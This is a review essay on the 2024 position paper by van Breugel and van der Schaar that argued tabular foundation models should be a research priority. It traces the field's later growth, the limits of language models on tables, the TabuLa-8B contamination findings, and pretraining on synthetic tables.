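# Mihaela van der Schaar and Boris van Breugel's case for making tabular foundation models a research priority

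## The 2024 argument that machine learning neglects tables

Tabular data is data in rows and columns, such as a hospital's patient records, a bank's list of loans or a national census. Each row is a case, and each column is a feature recorded for every case. In May 2024, in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Should Be a Research Priority*, Boris van Breugel and Mihaela van der Schaar argued that machine-learning researchers pay far too little attention to tabular data, and that some of them should start building large pretrained models for it, like the existing ones for text and images. Both worked at the University of Cambridge, and van der Schaar also had a post at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. ICML, one of the field's main conferences, published the essay that summer as a position paper, a category for arguments about what the field ought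 to do.

### What a learning algorithm does with a table

Here is a small invented table of hospital patients.

| Patient | Age | Smoker | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | no | 2 |
| B | 47 | yes | 4 |
| C | 61 | no | 6 |
| D | 72 | yes | 8 |
| E | 58 | yes | ? |

Prediction from a table means filling in a missing cell using the relation that the complete rows show between the other columns and the last one. Here, a learning algorithm would learn from patients A to D to predict the missing entry for patient E. This task is regression because the entry is a number; predicting a category, such as whether the patient will come back within a month, is classification. The table's layout gives the algorithm no information. Neighbouring words in a sentence or pixels in a photograph affect each other's meaning, but Kong and Das (2026) point out in *Introducing TabFM*, a Google Research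 announcement, that swapping two rows or two columns of a table doesn't change its meaning.

For years the standard tool for this job has been gradient-boosted trees, which most people run with the software packages XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The method starts with a crude guess and keeps correcting it. Here the first guess for everybody is the average stay of the four known patients, five days. The true stays differ from it by −3, −1, +1 and +3 days. The algorithm then finds the yes-or-no question about a feature that best separates the low errors from the high ones, which in this case is whether the patient is over 54. On average, the two younger patients stayed two days less than the guess and the two older ones two days more. After that correction the remaining errors are −1, +1, −1 and +1, and a second question, whether the patient smokes, accounts for all of them. Patient E, a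 smoker of 58, gets 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 days. Real implementations follow the same principle but use several questions per tree, apply only a fraction of each correction and often add up hundreds of trees.

Boosted trees have to be trained from scratch on every new table. What a model learns about age and smoking at one hospital doesn't carry over to the next, whose table may have different columns. Each new table also needs tuning by hand, and Kong and Das, who have a rival product to promote, write that data scientists spend "countless hours" on it.

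A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. A tabular foundation model has already been trained on many tables before a user gives it the one above. With Google's TabFM, for example, the user supplies all five rows at once, and the model returns the missing number in a single pass without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

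Van Breugel and van der Schaar wanted a model that could use related datasets when analyzing each one, a more ambitious goal than a quicker substitute for XGBoost. They called it a large tabular model (LTM) and set out four requirements for its design. With such a model, a hospital with forty patients could use what other hospitals' records show about age, smoking and length of stay.

### Fifteen papers out of 7,296

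Van der Schaar and van Breugel base their claim of neglect on a keyword search of the titles and abstracts of all papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences. They looked for papers that matched both a keyword for foundation models and a keyword for tables. They list 2 hits among 1,828 papers at one conference, 6 among 3,218 at another, and 7 among 2,250 at the third, for a total of 15 out of 7,296, or about 0.2%.

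The count is rough and errs in both directions. Several of the fifteen papers are not about tabular data, because the search matched words rather than topics. The search could also easily have missed work that pretrained a model on many tables but described this as transfer learning or meta-learning. For example, TabPFN is a 2022 model that predicts from small tables by in-context learning. Its original title described it as "a transformer that solves small tabular classification problems in a second" and did not mention foundation models. In *TabPFN-2.5*, its developers, the Prior Labs Team (2025), now call it the first tabular foundation model.

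These errors probably don't matter much. Even if the true number were three times the paper's count of fifteen, it would be well under 1% of the accepted papers.

A bigger problem is that the search counts only papers where two topics overlap, which is too narrow to support the abstract's complaint that tabular data gets "hardly any research attention". The search would have missed papers on better neural networks for one table at a time, and there were plenty of those. The reference list of *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) alone includes TabTransformer from 2020, a 2021 study that revisits deep-learning models for tables, and an investigation of why tree-based models still beat deep learning on typical tables. Researchers were studying tables, but by early 2024 very few had tried to pretrain one model across many tables, and the count does support that narrower claim.

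### Why researchers stayed away, and whether they were right to

Some topics deserve only a small share of papers, so a small share alone does not show neglect. Whether tabular data was neglected depends largely on why researchers had stayed away from it, and van Breugel and van der Schaar offer three explanations.

One obstacle is a shortage of data. The web is full of text and pictures but has few large collections of tables. The shortage persisted two years later, when Kong and Das called varied, high-quality tables "critically scarce" in public sources, because industrial tables tend to contain sensitive information and layouts that companies regard as proprietary. Google worked around the shortage by pretraining TabFM entirely on hundreds of millions of artificial tables, which a program produces by setting up random chains of cause and effect and recording the results as columns. Fundamental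 (2026), an American start-up, advertises a model built on "billions of tabular datasets", though its announcement does not make clear how many of them are real.

Van der Schaar and van Breugel also attribute the neglect to the difficulty of publishing. Simple methods, above all boosted trees, work well on tables, so a researcher who spends a year on a neural network that only matches XGBoost has little to show a reviewer. Tables are also hard to judge by eye. Anyone can see that a computer-generated hand has six fingers, but not that the link between age and blood pressure is too weak in a thousand rows of made-up patients. This makes it hard to demonstrate progress or spot failures.

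One of these explanations, the strength of existing baselines, may weaken van der Schaar and van Breugel's case. If boosted trees already extract nearly everything useful from a typical table, researchers had a good reason to stay away and there is little left to gain. The other explanations, a shortage of data and a lack of visible results, are obstacles that a determined group might overcome. Testing whether the baselines leave room for improvement requires comparing pretrained models with well-tuned trees, and few such comparisons existed in 2024.

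Van der Schaar and van Breugel's reasons to care about tables partly mirror their explanations for the neglect. Tables are common, and in many fields they are the "dominant modality", the main form in which data comes. Text and image models improved enormously as they grew, and almost nobody had tried scaling up models for tables. This is a reason to try it, but doesn't show that it would work. Finally, people can follow a paragraph unaided but need statistics to find a pattern in ten thousand rows, so a capable model for tables adds more to what they can already do than one for text. The difficulty of reading tables, which made the field unattractive, therefore also makes it valuable, and this argument is fair on the whole.

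Garnelo and Czarnecki make a broader claim for the importance of tables in *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*, a white paper from Fundamental. They argue that several celebrated successes of deep learning are really predictions from tables. In the search that found the antibiotic halicin, each molecule is a row, its properties are columns, and the missing cell is whether it works as an antibiotic. They say the same of weather forecasting, the search for new materials and the recommendation systems of large platforms. If all of that counts as tabular data, tables are certainly important, but machine learning hardly neglects them. Van Breugel and van der Schaar's case works better for the ordinary tables of a clinic or a statistics office.

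Van der Schaar and van Breugel also argue that an individual researcher can expect to have more impact working on tables than on text or images, and with less computing power. Their reasoning is that each additional researcher adds less in a crowded field. Thousands of people already work on language models, many with access to enormous data centres, while in 2024 a few dozen at most were working on pretrained models for tables.

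The argument needs three premises: tables are important, pretrained models for them are neglected, and such models are feasible. If tables were unimportant, neglecting them would do no harm. If the field were crowded, an extra researcher would add little, and if the models were impossible, work on them would be wasted. When van der Schaar and van Breugel wrote, the support for these premises was uneven. Few people would dispute that tables are important. The evidence for neglect was the rough count. For feasibility, they relied a good deal on the analogy with text and images, and they also discussed early models such as TabPFN.

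Van der Schaar and van Breugel want to shift the field's priorities only "ever so slightly", which makes their argument easier to accept. They say they are not delivering a "verdict" on which kind of data matters more. Their argument holds if the next researcher would achieve more on tables than on another language model, even if tables deserve less effort than language overall.

### What became of the neglect

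By the end of 2026, machine learning no longer neglected tables in the way van der Schaar and van Breugel had described. ICML 2026, in Seoul, included the second workshop on "Foundation Models for Structured Data", with 151 papers. In *Trends in tabular foundation research*, the blogger mindfulmodeler counted around 50 on time series (measurements ordered by time), which leaves roughly a hundred on tables and neighbouring subjects. This hundred is not directly comparable with the fifteen of 2024, because workshops usually accept papers more readily than main conferences do, and this one had invited papers on exactly this topic. Still, a field that can supply a hundred such papers to one workshop is an established one.

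The papers also went beyond plain regression and classification. Some applied the models to survival analysis (how long until a patient relapses or a machine fails), and others to working out cause and effect. Others covered choosing which rows to give a model as context, shrinking large models into small ones, and connecting them to AI agents. Benchmarks were a major theme, with some criticism of how narrow they are. mindfulmodeler was surprised by how little there was on scaling, which is the top priority in industry, and on databases with many tables that refer to one another.

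Large companies have meanwhile released their own models. Google published TabFM on June 30, 2026 and added it to BigQuery, its data-warehouse service, where users can get predictions with an ordinary database query. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi followed in September with *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026). Nvidia's Qu (2026) presented another model on September 29 in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular Sets a New Accuracy-Efficiency Frontier for Tabular Prediction*. Three weeks later, Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, listed the Kumo family, open-weight models for structured business data, alongside the company's models for language, robotics and biology. In November, Amazon's Kong (2026) reported in *Mitra-v2* that a wider mix of artificial training tables had improved the model.

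The largest public financial commitment came from SAP, the German maker of business software. In May 2026 SAP announced that it would buy Prior Labs, the Freiburg start-up behind TabPFN, and invest more than €1 billion in it over four years. SAP (2026) repeated the figure in July, when it completed the purchase. The investment is for building up the laboratory and is separate from the purchase price, which SAP has not disclosed. The only evidence of the price is a Pathfounders report, relayed by index.vn, in which unnamed sources put it at well over half a billion dollars in cash. According to SAP (2026), the company was offering its customers the latest version, TabPFN-3.5, by September.

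Nvidia's Kumo models are named after a start-up that Nvidia had bought a few months earlier. Nvidia paid at least $400 million, according to a single unnamed source quoted by The Information and relayed in Chinese by 芯东西 in *27亿，黄仁勋买下AI公司* (2026). Fundamental raised $255 million before its public launch in February. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Having Their Moment. Should You Pay Attention?*, the analyst firm BARC says that tabular foundation models went within five months from "a niche research topic to a category attracting billions in investment".

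A researcher who takes up tabular foundation models now joins a field with well-paid industrial teams, and Fundamental plans to spend part of its new funding on computing power. The advantage that van Breugel and van der Schaar promised to newcomers has surely shrunk, though it may survive in areas that industry has not pursued.

There is little reason to think the position paper brought any of this about. TabPFN came first, and it was a working model rather than an argument. According to the Prior Labs Team, dozens of methods now build on TabPFN and its successor. Kong and Das name TabPFN and a later model, TabICL, as the designs that TabFM combines, and do not mention the position paper. Fundamental's launch announcement does not mention it either, although the company started only five months after the paper appeared. Van der Schaar and van Breugel were early and right about the direction,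 but the work they called for was already beginning.

### Citations, and the fate of a name

Researchers who build and study tabular foundation models continue to cite the paper. *ConTextTab* (2025), on a model that takes account of what column names and entries mean, cites it, as does *ExplainerPFN* (2026), on estimating which features matter. Other 2026 papers that cite it are *End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models*; *LUCoS*, on choosing which rows to supply as context; *Thinking in Depth*, on inference; and *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, a healthcare case study. Judging by their titles, these are technical works that take the subject's worth for granted and don't set out to argue about research priorities.

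Van Breugel and van der Schaar coined the term "large tabular model", but "tabular foundation model", the phrase in their own title, has become the usual term and appears in the titles of most of the papers just listed. "Large tabular model" is still used occasionally. They used it again weeks later, with two colleagues, in the title of a paper on a model called LaTable, and it appears in the title of a study of continual learning that *Beyond IID* (2026) cites. Other new terms still appear too. *Data Language Models* (2026), for example, cites the position paper and proposes its own term.

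The most prominent user of the term "large tabular model" is the company Fundamental. It sells its product, NEXUS, as a "Large Tabular Model" and abbreviates the term to LTM, as van Breugel and van der Schaar did. But when Garnelo and Czarnecki explain the company's approach to a technical audience, they write "Tabular Foundation Models".

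## What the proposed model must do, and whether a language model could do it

Van Breugel and van der Schaar put few limits on what counts as a large tabular model. It might generate new rows or only summarise existing ones, and it need not be a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They list four properties that they call desirable, but not strictly necessary, for a model that learns from many tables and serves many purposes.

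### The four requirements

The model must handle mixed column types and missing values. A hospital table may contain a temperature, a ward name, an admission date and an empty cell for a blood test that nobody ordered. The empty cell means something different from a zero, and it can be informative because doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well.

Van Breugel and van der Schaar want a single model that can train on tables with different columns. A conventional neural network ties each input to one column, so it can't train on both a table with age and smoking and one with age, blood pressure and diagnosis. They suggest that a model trained on one table with features A and B, and another with B and C, might work out how A relates to C. The two tables alone usually don't determine that relation, because many relations between A and C fit the same data, so the model would have to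 rely on what it had learned from other data.

**Use of names and descriptions.** A body temperature of 38 is a fever in Celsius but not survivable in Fahrenheit. Only the column name or the description of the dataset shows which unit was used.

**Indifference to column order.** Write *x* for a row, *T* for a reordering of its columns and *f* for the model. If the output is a single prediction, such as a length of stay, the requirement is invariance:

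f(T(x)) = f(x)

If the output has one entry per column, such as a copy of the row with its gaps filled in, the requirement is equivariance:

f(T(x)) = T(f(x))

When age and smoking swap places in the input, they swap places in the output and nothing else changes.

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, is equivariant unless somebody adds information about position. The network turns each cell *i* into a vector, and from that vector computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, with the same learned matrices for every cell. The output for the cell is a weighted average of all the values:

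yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ)

The weights depend only on what the cells contain. Suppose the age cell gives weight 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the smoking cell. Swapping the two columns doesn't change these weights, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the age cell produces the same output in its new position. Averaging the outputs over all columns then gives a prediction that is the same for any column order. Language models add a position code to each vector because word order matters in a sentence. With such a code, the same age cell has a different vector in first place than in second, so the weights change.

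### Column order in released models

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (May 2026), Biloš, Wilson and colleagues examined how three released models treat column order. Amazon's Mitra has no position codes, and reordering rows or columns changed its predicted probabilities by at most 0.3 percentage points on average. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 use position information, and without a correction, reordering a dataset's columns could change their accuracy by up to 8 points. Developers usually correct for this by averaging predictions over several column orders.

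The position codes turned out to be nearly useless on ordinary data. Biloš and colleagues set one weight matrix in TabPFNv2 to zero and removed the position codes from TabICLv2, and benchmark accuracy hardly changed. Their detailed results show that these edits make the models invariant to only some column reorderings, although they describe the result as exact column invariance. TabPFNv2 processes columns in pairs, and after the edit its output stays the same when columns are swapped within a pair or the pairs are reordered, but it can still change when columns are paired differently. TabICLv2 becomes invariant to circular shifts, such as moving the last column to the front. Removing the codes from the older TabICLv1 does give full invariance, but lowers its benchmark score by about 15 points. Training that model from scratch without the codes lowers the score by only 0.8 points.

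Designers had a reason for adding position information, and Biloš and colleagues prove a limit that explains it. Take rows of three yes-or-no columns, written as 1 and 0, where the correct label is simply the value in the first column. Suppose a model encodes each row in a way that ignores column order completely. It then knows only how many 1s the row contains. There are eight possible rows:

| Number of 1s | Rows | Correct labels | Most the model can get right |
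|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 | 1 of 1 |

The best possible score is 6 out of 8, or 0.75, although a child could do the task perfectly. The best possible score is also 0.75 when the label depends on whether the first two columns differ.

So the invariance formula is too strict if *x* is a bare list of values. The ceiling disappears if each value is paired with its column's name, because "smoker: yes" stays distinct from "diabetic: yes" in any column order. A model that reads column names can therefore ignore their order without losing information. Mitra doesn't use names, yet it scored 0.96 and 0.97 on two datasets prone to this failure, level with TabPFNv2. Biloš and colleagues hypothesize that this is because Mitra processes the known labels from its first layer onward and never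 compresses a row into a single vector.

### Three objections to language models

Van Breugel and van der Schaar thought a language model was the wrong basis for a large tabular model, although using one looks like a shortcut. Language models already read column names, and a program can turn any row into text, whatever its columns. By 2024 several groups had fine-tuned language models to write new table rows. Van Breugel and van der Schaar's three objections mostly concern generating tables rather than predicting a label.

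The objection they develop furthest concerns numbers. A language model writes text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and it writes a number one token at a time. Their example is a model that has to produce random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has 102 tokens to work with: a minus sign, a decimal point and the pairs "00" to "99". Half of all draws are negative, so the minus sign needs a probability of 0.5. If the number is positive, "00" needs a probability of about 0.68, "01" about 0.27 and "02" about 0.04. After the decimal point the model needs a different set of a hundred probabilities for each of these beginnings. The ends of each set work out as follows:

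| Already written | Probability of "00" next | Probability of "99" next |
|---|---|---|
| 00. | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 01. | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| 02. | 0.025 | 0.002 |

The mean and standard deviation describe the whole curve, but the model has to learn hundreds of probabilities to imitate it, even for a single column that depends on no others. Nothing built into the model marks 1.89 as closer to 1.90 than to 90.89, because 1.89 differs from each by one token. A large network can certainly learn such probabilities, but learning them this way is inefficient. Van Breugel and van der Schaar prefer model types that handle continuous quantities directly, such as the diffusion models used for images.

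They also object that language models are poorly calibrated, meaning the probabilities the models assign don't match how often things happen. They cite a 2023 finding that language models sample poorly even from a uniform distribution, where every value is equally likely. Made-up patient records with the wrong proportions would mislead anyone who used them for statistics.

Their remaining objection to using a language model is that tables take too many tokens. At five tokens per cell, a table with 1,000 rows and 100 columns takes half a million. GReaT, one of the early systems they discuss, couldn't take more than 100 example rows, even with few columns. They point to a hybrid that needs less computation, in which a language model encodes the text in each cell once and a small transformer does the remaining processing.

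### The case for language models

The best argument for using a language model instead is that it can use the meaning of the columns before it is given any data. If the columns are cigarettes per day and lung disease, it can infer that they are related. Boosted trees have to learn that relation from labelled rows, and without them they can't predict at all.

In June 2024, a month after the position paper appeared, Gardner and colleagues applied this at scale in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024). They further trained Llama 3 8B, Meta's open language model with eight billion parameters, on 4 million tables with more than 2.1 billion rows. They had filtered these tables from TabLib, the collection of 627 million tables that van Breugel and van der Schaar had recommended as raw material. Without seeing any labelled rows, the resulting model, TabuLa-8B,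 was 17 percentage points more accurate than random guessing on 329 test tables. Gardner and colleagues reported that with a few labelled rows, it beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 points.

If those results reflect real learning, a language model trained on enough tables already does much of what van Breugel and van der Schaar wanted. It accepts any set of columns, uses the column names, and applies what it learned from some tables to others.

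### The re-examination of TabuLa-8B

Gorla and Puduppully argued in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (February 2026) that most of this performance comes from other sources. They retested TabuLa-8B on 165 of the 329 datasets and measured its lift, the gain in accuracy over always giving the most common answer. On a stroke dataset, the model was right 94.9% of the time, the same as always answering "no stroke".

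| Type of task | Datasets | Median lift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 64 | 2.5 |
| Several categories | 55 | −0.3 |
| Which quarter of the range a number falls in | 46 | 32.6 |

On 65 of the 165 datasets, the model had no positive lift over a baseline that predicts the most common answer in the test set. This comparison is harsher than it looks, because the model was given only four example rows and couldn't determine the true frequencies from them. Four rows are very little for any method to learn from, so a weak result doesn't contradict the reported advantage over XGBoost.

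The evidence of contamination is more damaging. Gorla and Puduppully searched the training tables for test data from the ten datasets where the model did best, and found some form of contamination in eight. They found all 753 rows of a dataset on women's employment, including the answers. Bitcoin prices that the model had to predict appeared in up to four training tables. In a task to name a Pokémon's type, they looked up the 98 cases that a comparison model had got wrong, and all 98 were in the training data with their correct labels. Another task was to give the day of the week for dates in exercise records. None of those records were in the training tables, but 844 rows of unrelated tables listed one sample date with its weekday, which removing duplicate rows would not have caught.

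Gorla and Puduppully also trained a control by fine-tuning the same Llama model on 50,000 general instructions that contained no tables. On the 119 category tasks, the control averaged 58.6% accuracy, which is 92.2% of TabuLa-8B's 63.5%. That ratio overstates how well the control did, since the untuned Llama model already reached 75% of TabuLa-8B's accuracy. The control beat the baseline by 1.6 points, while TabuLa-8B beat it by 6.5. With five contaminated datasets removed, training on tables still accounted for about a quarter of TabuLa-8B's improvement over the untuned model.

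Gorla and Puduppully gave the control extra practice with the answer format for the tasks about numbers. The control then matched TabuLa-8B on 14 datasets unrelated to share prices, with a lift of 6.7 against 6.5. TabuLa-8B kept a clear lead only on financial data, where they had found leaked answers. Training on millions of tables therefore seems to have taught the model something, but far less than the original scores suggested. They tested one model from 2024, and larger ones might do better.

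### Frontier models without tools

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (August 2026) tested a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a table as text, with labelled and unlabelled rows, and had it predict the missing categories in one go, without tools or code. Garnelo works at Fundamental, which sells a competing kind of model, but the experiments are specific enough for others to repeat.

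Garnelo and Czarnecki first checked whether Claude had memorised any of the datasets. They removed every row of one category from the prompt, then had the model classify rows of that category. A method that learns only from the prompt can't name a category missing from it, and all eight conventional methods scored zero. Claude named the missing category almost every time for the famous iris and breast cancer datasets. Garnelo and Czarnecki left memorised datasets out of their main analysis.

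They then tested five explanations for the model's poor predictions. Four of them failed:

- Pulling the categories further apart helped Claude much less than it helped simple methods such as logistic regression.
- Claude could find and copy a column that contained the answer among 60 others, so the text format didn't stop it from reading columns.
- Rounding numbers to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference.
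- Asking for fewer predictions at a time didn't help either.

Garnelo and Czarnecki combined each dataset's columns into varying numbers of new ones, each a random weighted sum of the originals. As the number of new columns grew, only Claude got worse, while the conventional methods stayed level or improved. With about 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common category.

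The rounding result only partly addresses van Breugel and van der Schaar's complaint about numbers. It suggests that splitting numbers into tokens isn't why language models predict categories badly. The Gaussian example is about writing numbers, which this experiment didn't test. The random sums also have no meaning, which removes a language model's main advantage. The results suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 was bad at finding statistical patterns across many columns by reading alone. They don't show how well it would do with a few informative columns and sensible names.

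In *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, a 2026 article for Prior Labs, Çelik and Purucker concede that language models do well with 64 labelled rows or fewer, where knowing what the columns mean matters more than statistics. They also admit that nobody has exhaustive figures comparing language models with tabular foundation models. Language models are absent from TabArena, the main public leaderboard, because they cost far more to run and may have memorised the public datasets. A fair comparison would need hidden datasets.

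In November 2026, *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) directly compared Google's TabFM with a fine-tuned open-weight language model and several tree-based models at predicting changes in companies' earnings for the following year. TabFM was the most accurate. It was also faster than the language model, though slower than some of the tree-based models. Google trained TabFM on artificial tables, so it can't have memorised the companies' later earnings. The language model's training data might have included them, which would have given it an advantage, but it was still less accurate than TabFM. Huang stresses that this is a single task.

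### Language models that use table models

A language model acting as an agent can write code, train boosted trees or call a tabular foundation model instead of doing the arithmetic itself, and none of the three objections applies strongly to that. *TabFM-Auto* (September 2026) describes coding agents that build a pipeline around TabFM for each dataset without changing TabFM's weights. One of the agents was Claude Code running Opus 5.

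The gains were large. *TabFM* (2026), from the same month, ranks methods on 51 datasets by Elo, the chess rating system. Adding an agent's pipeline raised TabFM's score from 1,769 to 1,941 on classification and from 2,055 to 2,392 on regression. By the usual Elo formula, the combination should beat TabFM alone on roughly 73% of classification comparisons and 87% of regression ones. The combination also gets far more computing time, since TabFM alone doesn't have to search for a pipeline.

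In *TabFM-Auto*, an agent running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse without TabFM than with it, even though it could train and combine any other models and had the same six hours per run. A stronger agent might close the gap, but for now agents are a new kind of user for tabular foundation models rather than a replacement for them. Cong, Eisenschlos and colleagues had argued for a similar division of labour in December 2025, with human experts still involved, in *Unlocking the Full Potential of Data Science Requires Tabular Foundation Models, Agents, and Humans*. Van Breugel and van der Schaar had also allowed for this in 2024, suggesting that a language model could sit between the user and the large tabular model.

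### Whether a single table is enough

Klein and Hoffart (2026), two researchers at SAP, raise a different objection in their position paper *Foundation Models for Tabular Data within Systemic Contexts Need Grounding*. They think the problem starts with treating a table as complete in itself. Business tables come from software that follows rules the tables don't contain.

Klein and Hoffart give the example of a company whose software requires a manager's approval for expenses of $5,000 or more. A model given only past expenses might put the threshold at around $4,800 and get some cases near it wrong. A model that could also read the rule would correctly classify $4,999 as needing no approval and $5,000 as needing it, without any examples. They therefore want models that take in linked tables together with the program code, policies and general knowledge behind them.

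Klein and Hoffart answer the objection that a company can simply run its own code by saying that a model should predict what will actually happen, including when an executive overrides the rule. Overrides make a better case for their proposal than the threshold itself, because they show up in the data but not in the code. They propose an "Operational Turing Test", in which a model is placed in an unfamiliar simulated company and must predict the outcome of a transaction and cite the rules that explain it. They assert that no existing tabular foundation model can pass, which is unsurprising because models like TabPFN don't take program code as input. A coding agent with access to the company's files would be a more interesting candidate.

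Klein and Hoffart cite van Breugel and van der Schaar's paper as an argument for the single-table approach, and accept that the approach is valid for "narrow, static tasks". SAP itself agreed to buy Prior Labs a few months later, so it evidently sees a use for single-table models.

Van Breugel and van der Schaar chose single tables because they are the simplest case. Each row is independent of the others, whereas in a hospital's database one patient may have a row in one table and dozens of dated measurements in another. They expected work on single tables to lay the foundation for harder kinds of data, such as electronic health records, which would have to come later.

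## Whether pretrained models beat models trained on one table

Van Breugel and van der Schaar thought that boosted trees still led in 2024 only because nobody had trained a large model across many tables. Sceptics thought such training could hardly help, because tables have too little in common. A table of house prices and a table of tumour measurements share no columns, units or subject, whereas English sentences all follow roughly the same grammar. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe the sceptics' view as the prevailing belief. They give the example that training a model on handwritten digits could hardly help it estimate house prices in California.

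### LaTable

Van Breugel and van der Schaar soon tried to build such a model themselves. *LaTable* (van Breugel, Crabbé and colleagues, June 2024) presents a diffusion model that generates new rows and meets the position paper's four requirements.

LaTable is a diffusion model. During training, it takes a real row, adds random noise to the entries and learns to estimate the originals. To make a new row, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps. It also receives the dataset's description and column names, which an existing language model has turned into vectors. This means it doesn't have to learn from the data that "sex" and "gender" mean nearly the same thing. For a column of categories, it produces a vector and gives the highest probability to the category whose vector is most similar.

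Van Breugel and colleagues trained one LaTable model on 78 of 83 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and held out the other five. They used LaTable to generate a synthetic copy of each of the 78, trained an XGBoost classifier on each copy and tested it on real rows. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

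| Data used to train the classifier | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Real rows | 0.895 |
| LaTable's rows | 0.874 |
| Rows from ARF, a generator built on trees | 0.853 |
| Rows from CTGAN | 0.842 |
| Rows from TVAE | 0.828 |
| Rows from TabDDPM | 0.757 |

LaTable closed half the gap between the best rival and real data. Its rivals were trained from scratch on each dataset, and LaTable's advantage was largest on the small datasets, which suggests that what it learned from some tables helped it with others. But LaTable had already trained on rows from all 78 datasets, so this result doesn't show that it could handle a dataset it hadn't seen.

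Van Breugel and colleagues tested LaTable on five held-out datasets. After fine-tuning on a few rows from each, it produced a wider variety of realistic rows than its rivals. It did worse than them zero-shot, when it had only the dataset's description and column names. Most columns in the five datasets had no close match among the training columns.

To improve the model with more data, van Breugel and colleagues trained another version on over 100,000 tables from Wikipedia. After fine-tuning, it did about as well as the original, but its zero-shot results were significantly worse. Wikipedia's tables have far fewer rows and columns than the datasets people usually analyse. They concluded that progress would depend on selecting good training tables, which is harder than collecting many.

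### Training on artificial tables

The approach that eventually overtook boosted trees is pretraining on artificial tables, as Google did with TabFM. TabPFN introduced it in 2022, and TabICL and Amazon's Mitra use it too. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, describes a recent version of the process:

1. A program draws the number of rows and columns at random.
2. It draws a random diagram of cause and effect, in which arrows connect variables without forming a loop.
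3. For each row, it fills the variables that have no causes with random numbers. It then works along the arrows and computes every other variable from its causes, using randomly chosen functions.
4. It picks some variables as the table's columns and one as the target to predict.
5. It finishes the table with further processing. Other developers, for example, delete cells so that the model learns to cope with missing values.

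Training then hides the target label in some of the rows. The network receives the rest of the table and assigns probabilities to the possible values of each hidden label. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct label, so it is 0.22 when *p* is 0.8 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats with a new table from a new random program. Memorising the relation in one table doesn't help with the next, so the network has to learn to infer a relation from whatever labelled rows it receives.

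*Seldon TFM family* (2026), a November report by the company Neuralk-AI, sets out the theory behind this. Let *D* be the labelled rows, *x* the row to predict, *y* its label and φ a program that could have produced the table. The best possible prediction is an average over all programs, weighted by how plausible the labelled rows make each one:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

Suppose only two programs were possible. One gives a patient a 90% chance of returning to hospital, and the other gives 20%. If the labelled rows make the first program three times as plausible as the second, the best prediction is the weighted average, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. Nobody can compute this average over every program that could generate a realistic table, but a network that minimises the penalty over enough artificial tables learns to approximate it.

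On this theory, a model does well on real tables to the extent that they resemble its artificial ones, and developers have found that improving the artificial tables improves performance. TabPFN-2.5 did poorly on rapidly oscillating quantities, so Prior Labs improved the wave-like functions in the program that generates its artificial tables, and TabPFN-3 does well on such quantities. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture of TabICLv2 and changed only its artificial tables. This raised its Elo rating by 228 points on regression tasks but by only 12 on classification.

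The first TabPFN could handle about a thousand rows of clean numerical data. Version 2, which *Nature* published in 2025, could handle 10,000 rows, including categories and missing values. According to *TabPFN-3*, version 2 was the first tabular foundation model to outperform tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. TabICL reduced the computation needed for larger tables by compressing each row into a single vector before comparing rows, and TabPFN-3 adopted that design to handle a million rows.

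These models predict one chosen column, but van Breugel and van der Schaar also wanted models of the whole table. *LimiX-2* (2026), from Stable AI and Tsinghua University, is closer to this. Its developers hid cells in any column during training, so the model can fill gaps anywhere in a table as well as predict a label. They too trained it only on artificial tables.

### How much real data a model needs

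TabDPT comes closer to what van der Schaar and van Breugel had in mind, because its developers trained it on a large collection of real tables. At each training step, they picked one column as the target and had the model predict it from some of the others.

In August 2026, Shaheen and colleagues, who include developers of TabDPT and TabPFN, reported that this method needs little real data. They trained 88 models, each on a single real table, and tested every model on 107 other datasets. A model trained only on images of handwritten digits, stored as a table of pixel values, predicted Californian house prices well. Another, trained only on a table of colleges, performed nearly as well as a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, even though the forest had been trained on each test dataset.

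Columns mattered much more than rows. When Shaheen and colleagues removed about 70% of the columns from the colleges table, the resulting model performed only about as well as simple linear methods. Removing the same share of rows did little harm. They attribute this to the number of prediction tasks a table offers. With *k* columns, there are *k* possible targets and about 2ᵏ⁻¹ ways to choose which other columns to use. A table with 10 columns therefore yields about 5,000 tasks, and one with 20 columns yields more than ten million. Models trained on five tasks did barely better than guessing, but they became good when trained on tens of thousands.

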